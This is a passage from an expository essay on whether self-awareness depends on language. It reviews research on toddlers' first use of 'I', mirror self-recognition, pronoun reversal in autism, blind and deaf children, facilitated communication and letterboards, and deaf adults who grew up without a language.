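According to Cooley, children learn "I" by noticing the feeling that goes with it. Other people stress "I" and "my" when they claim something or insist on doing something. A child who already has similar feelings recognises them and adopts the word. For example, when a child, B, wanted a knife, B's mother said "My knife" emphatically. About a quarter of an hour later, B said "Want that my knife", took it and repeated "My knife."

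On this account, B had the relevant feelings well before she had a word for them. At 14 months she would grunt and push other people away when they touched her mother, and Cooley thought she was expressing the idea of "mine" very clearly. That seems too strong, since she may have wanted her mother's full attention without any idea of herself as an owner. Cooley also admits that he began with theories about what he would find, including that children learn "my" in quarrels over possessions. When B was 24 months old, he still had not heard her use the word in a quarrel, but a month later she was nearly screaming "My book" when another child threatened to take it.

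### Understanding "my" and "your" before saying "I"

At 18 months, four months before the spools, B could respond correctly to "my" and "your". With four people sitting around her, she touched her own eye when somebody said "your eye" and the speaker's eye when somebody said "my eye". Girouard and colleagues found a similar gap of several months in groups of children.

If understanding "your eye" requires a thought about oneself, children have such thoughts well before they say "I". But it may not require one. When B was 12 months old and had just learned to touch her ear on hearing "your ear", Cooley thought the phrase was only a name for certain sensations. By 18 months she could tell "your" from "my" for several parts of the face. This is stronger evidence of self-awareness, but she might have learned only that "your" goes with the parts she could feel.

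Anyone defending Kant's argument could therefore move the crucial moment from saying "I" to understanding pronouns. This would be a substantial concession, because parents can notice when a child starts saying "I", whereas understanding develops gradually and researchers need careful tests to detect it.

### Mirrors, pronouns and pretend play

A better way to look for thoughts about oneself in children who do not yet say "I" is to use a test that does not involve pronouns. Most researchers have used the mirror mark test, in which a child sees a mark on its reflection and reaches for its own face. Lewis and Ramsay (2004), in *Development of Self-Recognition, Personal Pronoun Use, and Pretend Play*, linked mirror recognition with personal pronoun use and pretend play in the second year of life.

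Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonniere (1996), in *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, give a reason to expect pretend play to appear alongside self-recognition. A child who pretends that a block is a car has to keep in mind a situation that differs from the one it sees. They think recognising oneself in a mirror requires something similar, because a child cannot see its own face directly and has to connect the image with a mental model of itself. If learning pronouns draws on the same ability, then pretend play, self-recognition and pronoun use could appear at around the same age without any of them causing the others.

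*Self-representation and brain development* describes a search for a common basis in the brain for mirror recognition, pronoun use and pretend play. The researchers scanned 15 children aged 15 to 30 months, used the three behaviours to assess their self-representation, and measured the maturity of four brain regions. After allowing for age, they found that only the maturity of the left temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain near the ear, was related to self-representation. The researchers assumed that the three behaviours measure one thing, so their result cannot show whether a child needs pronouns to recognise itself.

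In *Variability in the early development of visual self-recognition*, Courage, Edison and Howe (2004) found that children recognised themselves in a mirror before they used personal pronouns or identified their own photographs. Shannon Edison's master's thesis, *The Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy*, gives a fuller account of the research.

Edison tested 90 children once each, ten at every month of age from 15 to 23 months. She also followed another ten children through the same ages and tested them every two weeks. Each child had several tasks:

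- **Mirror.** A parent secretly put blue paint on the child's nose, and the child had 90 seconds in front of a mirror to touch it.
- **Photograph.** The child had to pick out its own photograph from a set of three, on at least two of three attempts.
- **Toy.** The experimenter silently lowered a toy behind the child's head, and the child had to turn round to find it after seeing it in the mirror.

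She got the information about pronouns from parents. Parents whose children visited only once filled in a vocabulary checklist, and she counted a child as using pronouns if the parent had ticked "I", "me", "my", "mine" or "myself". For the children she followed over repeated visits, she also asked the mothers about pronouns each time.

The toy task tested whether children fail the mirror test because they do not understand mirrors. Of the children who came once, 24 per cent recognised themselves but did not find the toy, and 12 per cent found the toy but did not recognise themselves. Understanding where a reflected object is seems to be a separate skill from recognising oneself.

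### How researchers score an ordered scale

Edison used scalogram analysis to test whether the other three abilities appear in a fixed order. If the order is always mirror, pronouns, photograph, then a child who has a later ability should also have all the earlier ones. Only four of the eight possible combinations of these abilities fit that pattern.

| What the child can do | Fits the order? | Smallest change that would make it fit |
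|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Yes | None |
| Mirror only | Yes | None |
| Mirror and pronouns | Yes | None |
| All three | Yes | None |
| Pronouns only | No | Add the mirror, or remove pronouns |
| Photograph only | No | Remove the photograph |
| Mirror and photograph | No | Add pronouns, or remove the photograph |
| Pronouns and photograph | No | Add the mirror |

Edison found that 86 per cent of the children tested once fitted this order, as did 80 per cent of the children she followed over time. She also reported a coefficient of reproducibility of 0.87, which means that 13 per cent of the individual results would have to change for every child to fit the order perfectly.

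These figures don't quite match. If 14 out of 100 children fail to fit, and each needs one change, then 14 of the 300 results are wrong and the coefficient should be about 0.95. Edison cites a method that works from summary statistics, which may explain the difference. The percentage of children who fit is easier to interpret.

Even 86 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that 70 per cent of children pass the mirror test, 50 per cent use pronouns and 30 per cent pick out their photograph, and that these abilities are unrelated. By chance, 70 per cent of the children would still fit the order, and the coefficient would be 0.90, because many children pass the easy task and few pass the hard one. Edison treats any coefficient above 0.50 as evidence of a scale, which is much too lenient.

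Age makes chance agreement with the scale even more likely. Most 15-month-olds have none of these abilities and many 23-month-olds have most of them, so both groups fit the scale regardless of the order in which the abilities develop. The evidence about that order comes from children who have some of the abilities but lack others.

Edison also chose the order after seeing how the children behaved. She first tried the order that earlier research had led her to expect (toy, mirror, photograph, pronouns), but only 53 per cent of the children fitted it. She then dropped the toy task and put pronouns before photographs. This was sensible, because the toy task did not seem related to the others. But a scale adjusted to fit one set of children will usually fit them better than it fits new ones.

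This matters little for Kant's argument, because his critics need only some children who recognise themselves and do not yet say "I", not a fixed order. Edison found several such children. One passed the mirror test repeatedly, but the mother had not heard the child use a pronoun by the last of the 17 visits. Two more passed repeatedly and had only just begun to use pronouns when the visits ended. If touching the mark shows that a child is thinking about itself, these children were doing so for months without saying "I".

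### Sudden or gradual

Kant describes the change as sudden, and Edison's results partly support this. Among the children tested once, the proportion who passed the mirror test rose sharply between 16 and 17 months, but the proportion who used pronouns rose steadily with age.

Following the same children gives a very different impression, because a child can pass once and then fail for months. One boy touched the mark at 15 and a half months. From 16 and a half to 18 and a half months, he stared at his reflection or looked embarrassed but left the mark alone. He did not begin to pass on three visits in a row until 19 months. On average, the children first passed at 17.1 months but did not pass three times in a row until 19.1 months.

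Testing each child once hides this wavering, because a single visit gives only a pass or a fail. The jump at 17 months may also be partly due to chance, because with ten children at each age, each child who passes adds ten percentage points to the pass rate.

Pronoun use rose steadily in Edison's data partly because of how she measured it. She did not ask mothers whether a child had started to use pronouns and then stopped, so her record could not show a decline. B's father, by contrast, wrote down every few days which words she was using, and he found that "I" came and went for months. Pronoun use may waver as much as self-recognition when researchers track both equally closely.

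This makes it hard to say what it would mean for self-awareness and "I" to appear together. Three-quarters of the children tested once were using pronouns at 20 months, which is three months after the other group's average first success with the mirror but only one month after that group began to succeed consistently. The size of the gap therefore depends on the standard a researcher chooses for recognition.

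Children tested every two weeks passed the mirror and photograph tests earlier than those tested once, but did not use pronouns any earlier. Repeated testing therefore widened the gap between passing the mirror test and using pronouns in this group. Practice cannot explain why most of the children tested only once showed the same order.

### What else could explain the order

The mirror test may also miss children who recognise themselves. At 18 months, 60 per cent of the children in Edison's study touched the mark, and another 30 per cent stared at their reflection without moving much. She came to think that many of the staring children recognised themselves but either did not know how to respond or did not care.

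Asendorpf and colleagues tried to help such children. Before marking the child's face, an experimenter showed the child a doll with a spot of rouge under its eye and asked for help cleaning it. If the child later ignored the mark on their face, the experimenter offered a tissue and asked for help to "clean the face". This more than halved the number of unclear cases, according to Edison's summary.

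If the usual test misses some children, self-recognition begins even earlier than it seems, which weakens Kant's argument. The improved test has a drawback here, however, because it favours children who understand the request. Edison's own version also relied partly on language. She accepted "my nose" as a pass, so a child could pass by using a pronoun.

One of the children she followed seems never to have touched the mark and mostly just stared, although the mother had reported pronoun use for about five months. It is much more likely that the child recognised itself but did not touch the paint than that it said "I" without recognising itself.

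The pronoun data have the opposite weakness, because the checklist probably puts the first meaningful "I" too early. A tick shows that a parent has heard the word, but not whether the child used it correctly or only in a phrase learned whole, such as "gimme my ball". Some children with a tick may have been at the same stage as B when she echoed "I see". Correcting for this would lengthen the gap between recognising oneself in a mirror and using pronouns meaningfully.

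Vocabulary is a more serious problem, because children who recognise themselves tend to know more words. In Edison's research, children who passed the mirror test could say 140 words on average, compared with 74 for those who failed. They were also older, so she compared 15- to 17-month-olds who passed with 21- to 23-month-olds who failed. The younger group averaged 76 words and the older group 202, but the difference was not statistically significant. She concluded that language and self-recognition develop together.

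That does not follow, because the older children knew nearly three times as many words, and individual children varied so much that the statistical test could easily have missed a real difference. If anything, the averages suggest that a child can know a couple of hundred words and still fail the mirror test.

Edison mentions two opposing theories that would explain a connection between language and self-recognition. The philosopher George Herbert Mead argued in 1934 that the self develops through language, which lets children see themselves as others do. Mark Howe and Mary Courage suggested in 1997 that children must recognise themselves before they can use pronouns. The order in which self-recognition and "I" appear favours Howe and Courage. It does not rule out a version of Mead's theory in which the self develops through gestures, names and the first few dozen words, since almost all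 the children who pass the mirror test have these.

A third possibility is that word learning and self-recognition both depend on general mental development. Edison cites research on children with Down's syndrome, who recognised themselves in a mirror only once they reached a mental age of about 15 months, whatever their actual age. A child whose thinking develops quickly could learn many words and recognise itself early without either ability helping the other.

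### Autistic children

If "I" and self-awareness appeared together, children who find pronouns unusually difficult should also have trouble recognising themselves. Autistic children are the best-known test case, because researchers have long associated autism with calling oneself "you". In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists thought this meant that autistic children could not tell themselves from other people.

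Mirror studies do not support that explanation. Edison summarises experiments published in 1984 by Dawson and McKissick and by Spiker and Ricks, in which some autistic children wiped the mark off their noses as soon as they saw a mirror, with no change of expression and very little embarrassment. They evidently recognised themselves, though they may not have minded how they looked to other people.

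The children who passed the test were not necessarily the same ones who took part in studies of pronoun reversal, so it would be best to test both abilities in the same children. Edison also reports that autistic children seemed to need a certain level of development, including communicative speech, to pass. This might mean that language helps children recognise themselves, or only that children who speak very little are less likely to understand the test or cooperate with it.

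Pronouns can be a poor guide to self-awareness. Evans and Demuth describe a boy, Ethan, whose vocabulary at 18 months was in the 99th percentile and who was diagnosed at five with Asperger's syndrome, now part of the autism spectrum. For several months he reversed most of his pronouns. At 22 months, for example, he said "I got you out?" when he meant that his mother had got him out. But at 19 months he had used "I" correctly to ask for a drink, saying "I want bottle". Evans and Demuth think he had difficulty keeping track of points of view in conversation, whereas another child, Naima, had misunderstood the word "you".

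Researchers disagree about how closely pronoun reversal is tied to autism. Older descriptions treat it as characteristic of autistic children and rare in others. But many of the very early talkers Dale and Crain-Thoreson studied also reversed a pronoun at least once, so a reversal in a single recording is poor evidence of autism. Even if reversal is characteristic of autism, many autistic children may rarely do it.

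Yuriko Oshima-Takane proposed that some autistic children may pay less attention to the overheard conversations from which children learn "you", an explanation that doesn't involve the self. She and Benaroya had autistic and non-autistic children watch people using pronouns with each other, and both groups improved. A short demonstration is more likely to have taught the autistic children how a word works than to have given them a self-concept.

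### Blind and deaf children

The psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg reported that blind children begin to say "I" late, and linked this to their difficulty in forming an image of themselves without sight. If she was right, the late "I" would be a sign that they form a self-concept late, which would fit Southgate's theory that infants acquire a self-concept by being looked at.

But blindness also makes pronouns harder to learn, because a blind child can't see whom a speaker is facing and has to work out who "you" is from voices and what people say. Miguel Pérez-Pereira studied a visually impaired child who persistently reversed pronouns. According to Evans and Demuth's summary, he found no single cause. The child often imitated other people's phrases, and may also have had trouble keeping its own point of view separate from theirs. Only the second explanation involves the self, so a late or reversed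 pronoun in a blind child can't show by itself that the child lacks a self-concept.

In American Sign Language, a signer says "I" by pointing to himself or herself and "you" by pointing to the person addressed. Laura Petitto reported in 1987 that deaf children make mistakes with these signs, including pointing at the other person to mean themselves. The mistakes are surprising because the signs seem easier to learn than spoken pronouns, since they point directly at the person they refer to.

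It seems more likely that the children had begun to treat the point as a word than that they did not know which person they were. A child who points at its mother when asking for food for itself presumably still wants to be the one who eats. Adults who sign to the child point at the child to mean "you", so the child may take that movement to be its name, just as Naima took "you" to be hers. When the child copies the movement, it points away from itself.

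The signs do not seem to give children a head start either. Edison cites research by Bates and colleagues that found no signs for oneself before 18 months, and children generally begin to point to themselves at about the same age as they begin to use "I" and "me". This is the best evidence for something like Kant's view in any of these groups. If only the oddity of the word "I" held children back, they should be able to refer to themselves earlier with an easy gesture. They do not, which suggests that they also need something else. This could be a self-concept or merely a reason to single themselves out in conversation. An infant who wants to be picked up, for example, does not need a sign for itself, because raising its arms makes clear who it means.

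### Languages that leave out "I"

In many languages, a child's first "I" is difficult to identify. A hungry Spanish speaker says *tengo hambre*, and the verb ending shows that the speaker means himself or herself. People usually leave out the pronoun *yo*. Spanish-speaking children therefore have less use for a separate word, but that is no reason to conclude that they become aware of themselves later than English-speaking children.

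Kant says that speakers of every language must think the "I" when they speak in the first person, even if they do not express it with a special word. On Ehrsam's interpretation, any linguistic form that refers to the speaker can play the same part as "I". A defender of the argument can therefore count the Spanish first-person verb ending as equivalent to "I".

Japanese speakers often refer to themselves by their position in a relationship. A father talking to his child, for example, may call himself "father" where an English speaker would say "I". English-speaking parents do this too. Naima's mother sometimes called herself "mommy" when talking to her daughter. These adults presumably still think of themselves in the first person when they use such terms.

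If a name can express a first-person thought when an adult uses it, it may do so when a child does. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues give weak evidence that the choice of word does not matter much, though it concerns memory more than thought. Their experiment tested whether using one's own name made a difference to whose toys infants remembered better. The results were about two and a half times as likely if it made no difference as if it did.

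How children use their own names is more persuasive. When B said "Baby wash hands" at 23 months, she meant that she wanted to wash. Philosophers are right that a name can fail to express a first-person thought, as when John Perry believes that John Perry is making a mess and keeps pushing his cart. But this happens only when someone has forgotten or failed to notice who he is. When Karl announced that Karl wanted to eat, he presumably expected to be fed.

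## Children who understand language but never speak

B and Naima revealed what they thought about themselves by talking, which a child who never talks cannot do. Such a child may still understand what people say, and therefore have language, but can easily be mistaken for a child without it. That mistake could lead to two opposite arguments, and both would fail. Someone who thinks a self-concept depends on language could argue that the child probably lacks one. Someone who disagrees could argue that the child is plainly self-aware, so language must be unnecessary.

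### A boy who could not articulate words

In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg published a report on a young boy who had never been able to speak but understood English. The boy carried out spoken instructions and answered grammatically complicated questions.

The grammar matters because a child can obey "Get your shoes" by knowing only the word "shoes", or by noticing that everyone is about to go out. A question like "Did the dog that chased the cat run away?" is harder to answer from single words, since they do not show which animal the question is about.

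Lenneberg gave some instructions by tape recorder, in case the boy had been following people's glances and gestures. The boy obeyed those too, so he must have understood the words unless somebody in the room was cueing him.

The case is also evidence against the theory that we understand speech by silently working out how we would say the same thing. Unlike adults who lose their speech after a brain injury but still understand others, this boy had never had any practice at talking. Lenneberg later wrote that a child who is prevented from speaking can still acquire language, and that only signs of understanding will then reveal it. One case shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

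### Children with cerebral palsy

Cerebral palsy is a group of movement disorders caused by damage to the developing brain. *Implementing the language comprehension test C-BiLLT* cites estimates that 15 to 30 per cent of children with cerebral palsy and extensive motor impairments cannot use speech to communicate at all. Many of them also cannot take most language tests, which require a child to speak, point or handle small objects.

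The C-BiLLT is a computer test of spoken language comprehension designed to avoid this problem. Children answer however they normally control a device, such as by touching a screen or looking at part of it. *The UK C‐BiLLT* describes trials of the British version with 424 children without developmental disabilities. The researchers compared the children's scores with their scores on an established language test.

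Children with cerebral palsy vary a good deal in how well they understand language, and those who cannot speak tend to understand less. *Factors associated with spoken language comprehension in children with cerebral palsy*, a review of earlier research, lists five studies that found a link between speech and comprehension. In one of the five, however, the speech problems of 48 teenagers were unrelated to how well they understood grammar. The same brain damage could affect both abilities, and people may talk less to a child who does not answer, so a link need not mean that speaking helps children understand.

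People who have never spoken can apparently rehearse words in their heads. In 1989 the psychologists Dorothy Bishop and Janet Robson reported that people with cerebral palsy who had been speechless from birth could judge whether words rhymed, and had short-term memory as good as that of comparable people who could talk. They also remembered short words better than long ones. The usual explanation is that long words take longer to repeat silently, so fewer of them can be kept in memory. If that is right, inner speech does not have to begin as speech aloud.

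Some people who do not speak use communication aids, including devices that speak for them. In *Making my voice and owning its future*, Preece, Sullivan and colleagues explain how they wrote as a group although Preece, who uses such an aid, does not read. They combined sentences Preece had already composed with remarks from their discussions, edited them into passages of about a hundred words in the first person singular, read these together, and rewrote them until Preece was satisfied. The wording is partly the group's, but someone who composes sentences about their own life and rejects drafts that misrepresent it has a self-concept.

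These cases do test theories in which talking itself matters to consciousness. Rosenthal's account of conscious thoughts and Dennett's account of the unified brain both rely on learning to talk, though signing or using a communication aid could presumably serve as well. A child who understood language for years before having any way to produce it would be a harder case for these accounts. If that child's thoughts were conscious all along, understanding other people's words must have been enough.

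### How much minimally speaking autistic children understand

Some autistic children speak late and others hardly speak at all. *Analyzing the genetic profile of autistic children and adolescents* reports that 50 to 60 per cent of autistic children say little or nothing at around age three, but that 60 to 80 per cent have developed language by six or seven. Saul, Cooke and colleagues (2026) say in *Sub-groups of spoken language and broader communication skills* that 25 to 30 per cent of autistic people remain minimally verbal, a term that covers both people who say nothing and people who use a few dozen words.

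Saul and colleagues studied 193 minimally verbal British children aged 4 to 12, of whom 77 per cent had an autism diagnosis. They watched each child play, tested how well the child could copy sounds and movements, and gave parents a list of 51 common first words. On average, parents said their child understood 36 of the words and could say 13.

The researchers then grouped 181 of the children by their patterns of scores. In four of the groups, understanding and speech were at roughly similar levels, from very low to fairly high for the sample. The 56 children in the other two groups understood much more than their speech suggested. These two groups overlapped with the others, so 56 is only a rough count. But Chen and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a quarter of a larger sample of 1,579 minimally verbal autistic people aged 5 to 18.

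Other minimally verbal children understand very little. In *Early trajectories and moderators of autistic language profiles*, about a fifth of the autistic preschoolers were minimally verbal at four. Their average scores for both speaking and understanding were about 22, on a scale where typical children score about 100. A few of these children may have understood a lot, but most clearly did not.

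*Are there distinct levels of language comprehension in autistic individuals*, a large survey of parents, found that a third of the autistic people with the best comprehension, who could follow complex sentences, spoke little or not at all. This does not mean that a third of autistic people who speak little can follow complex sentences, and the finding relies on parents' reports.

### Testing comprehension without spoken answers

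Parents may credit a child with understanding a sentence when the child has only recognised the situation. Direct tests can underestimate understanding, because a child may understand a question and not answer it. Saul and colleagues asked children to choose which of two pictures matched a spoken word. The average score was 3.9 out of 12, below the 6 or so expected from random choices. Part of the reason is that 19 per cent of the children were given zero without taking the test, because an adult who knew them was certain they would not manage it. Many of the others presumably made no choice on some questions.

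Eye tracking requires less cooperation. A researcher can say "ball" and measure whether the child looks longer at a ball than at a shoe. Brain recordings require less still, since a listener's brain responds differently to a word that does not fit the sentence. The neuroscientist Alexandra Woolgar is now recording electrical activity in the brains of people who do not speak, looking for signs that they understand spoken language. A clear response would be good evidence of some understanding, but a missing one would be harder to interpret because these signals are often too faint to detect reliably in one person.

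Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, tested whether 31 nonspeaking autistic people knew how to spell (*Jaswal et al., 2024*). Participants tapped letters as they lit up on a tablet, and were faster when the letters spelled a sentence they had just heard than when the order was meaningless. This suggests that they knew which letter was likely to come next, but it does not show that they could write a sentence of their own.

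*Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, a reply on a website critical of assisted typing, suggests a simpler test, in which someone hands the person a note asking whether they want to watch a video or go outside, and sees whether they fetch the tablet that plays videos. Fetching it would be more convincing evidence of reading, although someone who understood the note might still ignore it.

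Reading aloud proves even less. *Visual recursion without recursive language?* describes A., a minimally verbal autistic boy of 11 who began reading words aloud from picture cards at about two and a half. The words he understands are mostly nouns for things that can be pictured. His family speaks to him in slow, simplified Spanish without pronouns.

### Who writes facilitated messages

If nonspeaking people could type, they could tell us about their experiences. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports a nonspeaking person's hand or arm while the person points to letters. The method spread rapidly in the early 1990s, when children whom doctors had considered severely disabled seemed to produce fluent sentences about their lives.

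Researchers can test whether the user or the facilitator is writing by giving them different information. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested the 12 most competent users at an institutional autism programme this way. Each user and facilitator looked at a picture at the same time, and the user then typed what it showed. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the picture the facilitator had seen. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people before and after 20 hours of training. None showed any unexpected ability when the facilitator could not see or hear the questions.

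Defenders of the method say that such experiments make people anxious, and that some autistic people have trouble finding an exact word on demand. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi tried to meet these objections in *Authorship in facilitated communication* (2014). They tested all 11 children who regularly used the method at two Finnish schools. The children's own speech therapist ran the sessions, facilitators closed their eyes instead of sitting behind a screen, and approximate answers counted as correct.

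| Task | What the facilitator saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | The same object | 63 of 72 |
| Reading words | The same words | 18 of 28 |
| Naming objects | Nothing | 1 of 49 |
| Naming pictures | A different picture | 0 of 34 |
| Describing pictures | One loosely related word | 0 of 35 |
| Reading words | Different words | 2 of 72 |

Anxiety does not explain why the children so often gave the facilitator's answer, though it might explain why they did badly when the facilitator did not know the answer. In the reading task, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of the 72 trials in which the child had seen a different word. When the therapist secretly turned the keyboard face down, two children turned it back over, but the others carried on "typing" on a blank surface with a facilitator whose eyes were closed.

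*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a review of the experimental evidence, concluded that facilitators write the messages. Facilitators usually do not know they are doing this. The standard explanation is that they make small unconscious movements, like people whose hands move the pointer on a Ouija board.

These results do not show that the children had nothing to say, and for two of them the method concealed language they had. One boy could write his own name with a pen, but when a facilitator helped him with eyes closed, he produced a string containing none of the letters in his name. A girl typed nonsense when naming pictures with a facilitator, but named the same pictures correctly in speech and in her own writing.

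Before the main tests, one child's facilitated answer to a question included "I want to be sure that I will be understood right." If the child wrote this, it is excellent evidence that the child has a self-concept and even thinks about other people's thoughts. But the facilitator is an adult who has all of these abilities, so we would expect such sentences whether or not the child has them. Even a moving or detailed message provides almost no evidence about the child's inner life until somebody shows who wrote it.

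Mistakes about who wrote a message can also do serious harm. In 1992 a 16-year-old autistic girl, Betsy Wheaton, appeared to accuse her father and brother of sexual abuse through a facilitator. Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, recounts how the communication specialist Howard Shane showed Wheaton and the facilitator separate pictures. Every correct answer matched what the facilitator had seen.

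Some evidence suggests that users contribute something to facilitated writing. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of both the user's and the facilitator's style in it. But the paper acknowledges that its analysis cannot show which of them supplied the content, and evidence about inner life has to come from the content.

### The dispute over letterboards

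In newer methods, the helper holds up a letter board without touching the person, who points to one letter at a time. Soma Mukhopadhyay developed the Rapid Prompting Method while teaching her autistic son Tito. Elizabeth Vosseller, who trained with her, created a similar method called Spelling to Communicate. Both methods are based on the assumption that many nonspeaking people understand far more than they can show because they have difficulty controlling their movements.

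That assumption is plausible for some people, such as the children in Saul's study who understood much more than they said. Saul and colleagues suggest that a problem with planning or producing speech sounds may limit how much those children speak. But composing essays takes far more language skill than knowing a few dozen words or following an instruction, and many letterboard users had little teaching in reading or spelling.

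A helper can influence the answers without touching the person who is spelling. The Oman Observer describes Mukhopadhyay sometimes tapping under the board or leaning towards a letter while a young woman spelled. Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller acknowledge that a helper can steer the answers, but they refuse to take part in blinded tests, which they say put severely disabled people under unfair pressure to prove themselves.

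In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (2026), Schlosser, Howard and colleagues looked for studies of these methods that could establish authorship and found none. They recommend that people stop using the methods until independent tests show that the methods work. In The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, Jaswal objects that the review's criteria were too narrow and excluded evidence such as eye tracking.

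Jaswal published an eye-tracking study in 2020 in which letterboard users tended to look at a letter before pointing to it. He concluded that they were spelling their own thoughts. The result is evidence against random pointing. But a person might also look at the next letter because the helper had shifted the board or leaned slightly, so the study does not rule out critics' concern that the helper influences the spelling.

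A message-passing test of the kind given to Wheaton would show whether the messages are the child's own. Researchers once gave such a test to a mother and her minimally verbal son and found no evidence that the messages were his. The journal that had accepted the study never published it, because the mother withdrew her consent over a loss of anonymity. A test of one pair would also have shown little about other users.

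Autism researchers remain divided over assisted communication. In *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance*, Prizant (2026) describes coming to accept it long after he was introduced to it in 1991. David Amaral of the University of California, Davis, thinks some autistic people may benefit, and wants message-passing tests with enough participants to find out which. Woolgar has begun blinded tests. Testing seems the right approach because the answer may differ from person to person. The stress of being tested is a concern, but it is a reason to make the tests gentle, as the Finnish researchers did, rather than to accept the messages untested.

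### People who type alone

Some people who began with a letterboard now type or write without anyone holding the board. Tito Mukhopadhyay is the best-known example, and his mother estimates that about 15 of the thousands of people she has trained can do the same. *Independent typers exist* (Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues, 2026) cites such people as a reason to study assisted typing. *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication* (Beals, Hemsley and colleagues, 2026) disputes the case that Jaswal's group had made for studying it.

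When someone types without help or cues from anyone, there is no more reason to doubt that the words are theirs than there is with any other writer. Their descriptions of pain, embarrassment or frustration deserve as much trust as a speaking person's. Their ability to type alone does not prove that they wrote what they spelled earlier with a helper, and it is little evidence about the many people who never learn to type alone.

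Nonspeaking people who type without help cannot show what it is like to have no language. A woman who types that she was lonely as a silent child may be remembering accurately, but she may have understood speech throughout her childhood.

### Children with the least language

Children who speak little and understand little are more relevant to whether consciousness depends on language. In Saul's study, 28 children had the lowest scores on every measure of communication. Researchers could use the mirror mark test to look for a self-concept in children like these. Edison reports a link between speech and passing this test in autistic children, but speech is a poor measure of language in this group, so researchers would have to test self-recognition and comprehension in the same children.

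If a child who understood almost no words touched the mark in a mirror test, that would be evidence that mirror self-recognition does not require much language. A failure would be much less informative, especially because many of these children have intellectual disabilities.

Even A., whose family avoids pronouns, knows a fair number of nouns, and most of the children in Saul's study understood some words. People who communicate through aids or type alone show that self-awareness does not require speech, but they all have language. Deaf children who grow up without sign language are a better test of whether self-awareness requires language, because many of them have no intellectual disability and lack language only because nobody around them uses one they can perceive.

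## People who grow up without a language

At least 90 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents. These parents very rarely know a sign language already (Begby, 2023, *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*). Most of the children eventually learn a sign language at school or from other deaf people. Where there are no schools for them, some grow up without learning any language, spoken or signed.

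People who grow up without a language provide the closest thing to a direct test of whether consciousness needs language to develop. But almost all of them invent gestures, which have some of the structure of a language, and the most detailed accounts of life without language come from people who learned one later and had to rely on memory.

### Gestures that deaf children invent

Home sign is a gesture system that deaf children invent when they have no access to a sign language. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow writes in *Mind Hidden in Our Hands* that home signs take on many of the forms and functions of language.

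Young homesigners mime actions and usually point to the people and things involved, according to *Creating a communication system from scratch*. A child who wants someone to open a jar might point at the jar and then twist an imaginary lid. Goldin-Meadow found that children tended to gesture in a regular order, with the thing acted on before the action. They probably did not learn this order from their parents, because the gestures hearing people make while talking have much less structure. In *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025) compared deaf children's handshapes with their hearing mothers' and concluded that the children had begun to create something comparable to the sound system of a spoken language.

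Homesigners can also refer to things that are not there. A boy Goldin-Meadow calls David once pointed at the chair where his father usually sat and made a gesture for sleeping, to say that his father was asleep in another room. *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* describes research in which homesigning children first gestured about events that had just happened or were about to happen, and later about the distant past and future. Hearing children went through the same stages, but began over a year earlier and talked about such events more often.

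Nobody had taught David a sign for an absent person, so he probably had the thought about his father before he found a way to express it. Inventing the gesture may still have made such thoughts easier to have, and the delay suggests that a ready-made language helps.

Homesigners point at themselves too, but this is not always evidence of a self-concept. David once asked for a Donald Duck toy by pursing his lips like a duck's bill and pointing at them, using his own face to refer to the duck. Even a child who points at its chest to ask for food may be doing little more than an infant who raises its arms to be picked up. The evidence is better when someone points at himself while describing what he did last week, because he has to represent himself at another time. Coppola and So (2005), in *Abstract and Object-Anchored Deixis*, studied adult homesigners in Nicaragua to find out how pointing,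 an everyday gesture, becomes part of grammar, as it has in American Sign Language.

Researchers disagree about how much grammar home sign has. Begby sees only minimal evidence of sentence structure, whereas Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, say that mature systems have regular word forms and grammatical subjects. If language is any system of signs combined by grammar, homesigners have at least a rudimentary one. They are therefore a good test of whether consciousness depends on learning a language from other people, but not of Edmund Rolls's theory, in which consciousness requires only some rule-governed system of symbols in the brain.

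### A man who learned his first language at 27

The best-known person to learn a first language as an adult is a profoundly deaf Mexican immigrant whom Susan Schaller calls Ildefonso. Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* (2010) explains that his hearing parents could not teach him sign language, and suggests that adults who, like him, grew up without a language may not be as rare as we think.

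In her book *A Man Without Words*, Schaller describes meeting him in a class for deaf adults in Los Angeles when he was 27. At first he copied every sign she made, as if that were what she wanted. She then stopped addressing him and acted out lessons for an imaginary pupil in an empty chair. After watching for several days, he suddenly understood that the sign for a cat stood for cats. He pointed at one thing after another to learn its name, then began to cry.

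Schaller thought he was grieving over what he had missed. If she was right, he was comparing his own life with other people's, which requires a self-concept. He had known what a name was for only a few minutes, so he is unlikely to have acquired that concept through language. But Schaller was interpreting his tears, and he could not tell her what they meant.

His life before the class is also evidence. He had crossed a border, found work and dealt with strangers. He reacted strongly to the colour green, which Schaller eventually connected with Border Patrol uniforms and immigrants' green cards. His reaction suggests that he remembered particular encounters, though he might have learned to fear the colour without recalling how.

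Once Ildefonso could sign, Schaller repeatedly asked him what his life had been like before. He told her little except that it had been a dark time and that he had been stupid. He made this judgement after he had learned to see his earlier life as other people did, and we cannot infer from it whether he had thought about himself at the time.

Schaller's observations of Ildefonso's deaf friends, to whom he introduced her, are more informative. They had no sign language either, and they entertained one another at length with mimed stories, including stories about crossing the border. Telling such a story requires remembering one's own past and presenting oneself as a character in it. These men appear to have recollected events without language, which would refute Daniel Dennett's hypothesis. Dennett could reply that their shared mime was already a language of sorts. The evidence also comes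 only from Schaller, who did not test Ildefonso systematically and published her book more than ten years after she met him.

### Reasoning about what other people believe

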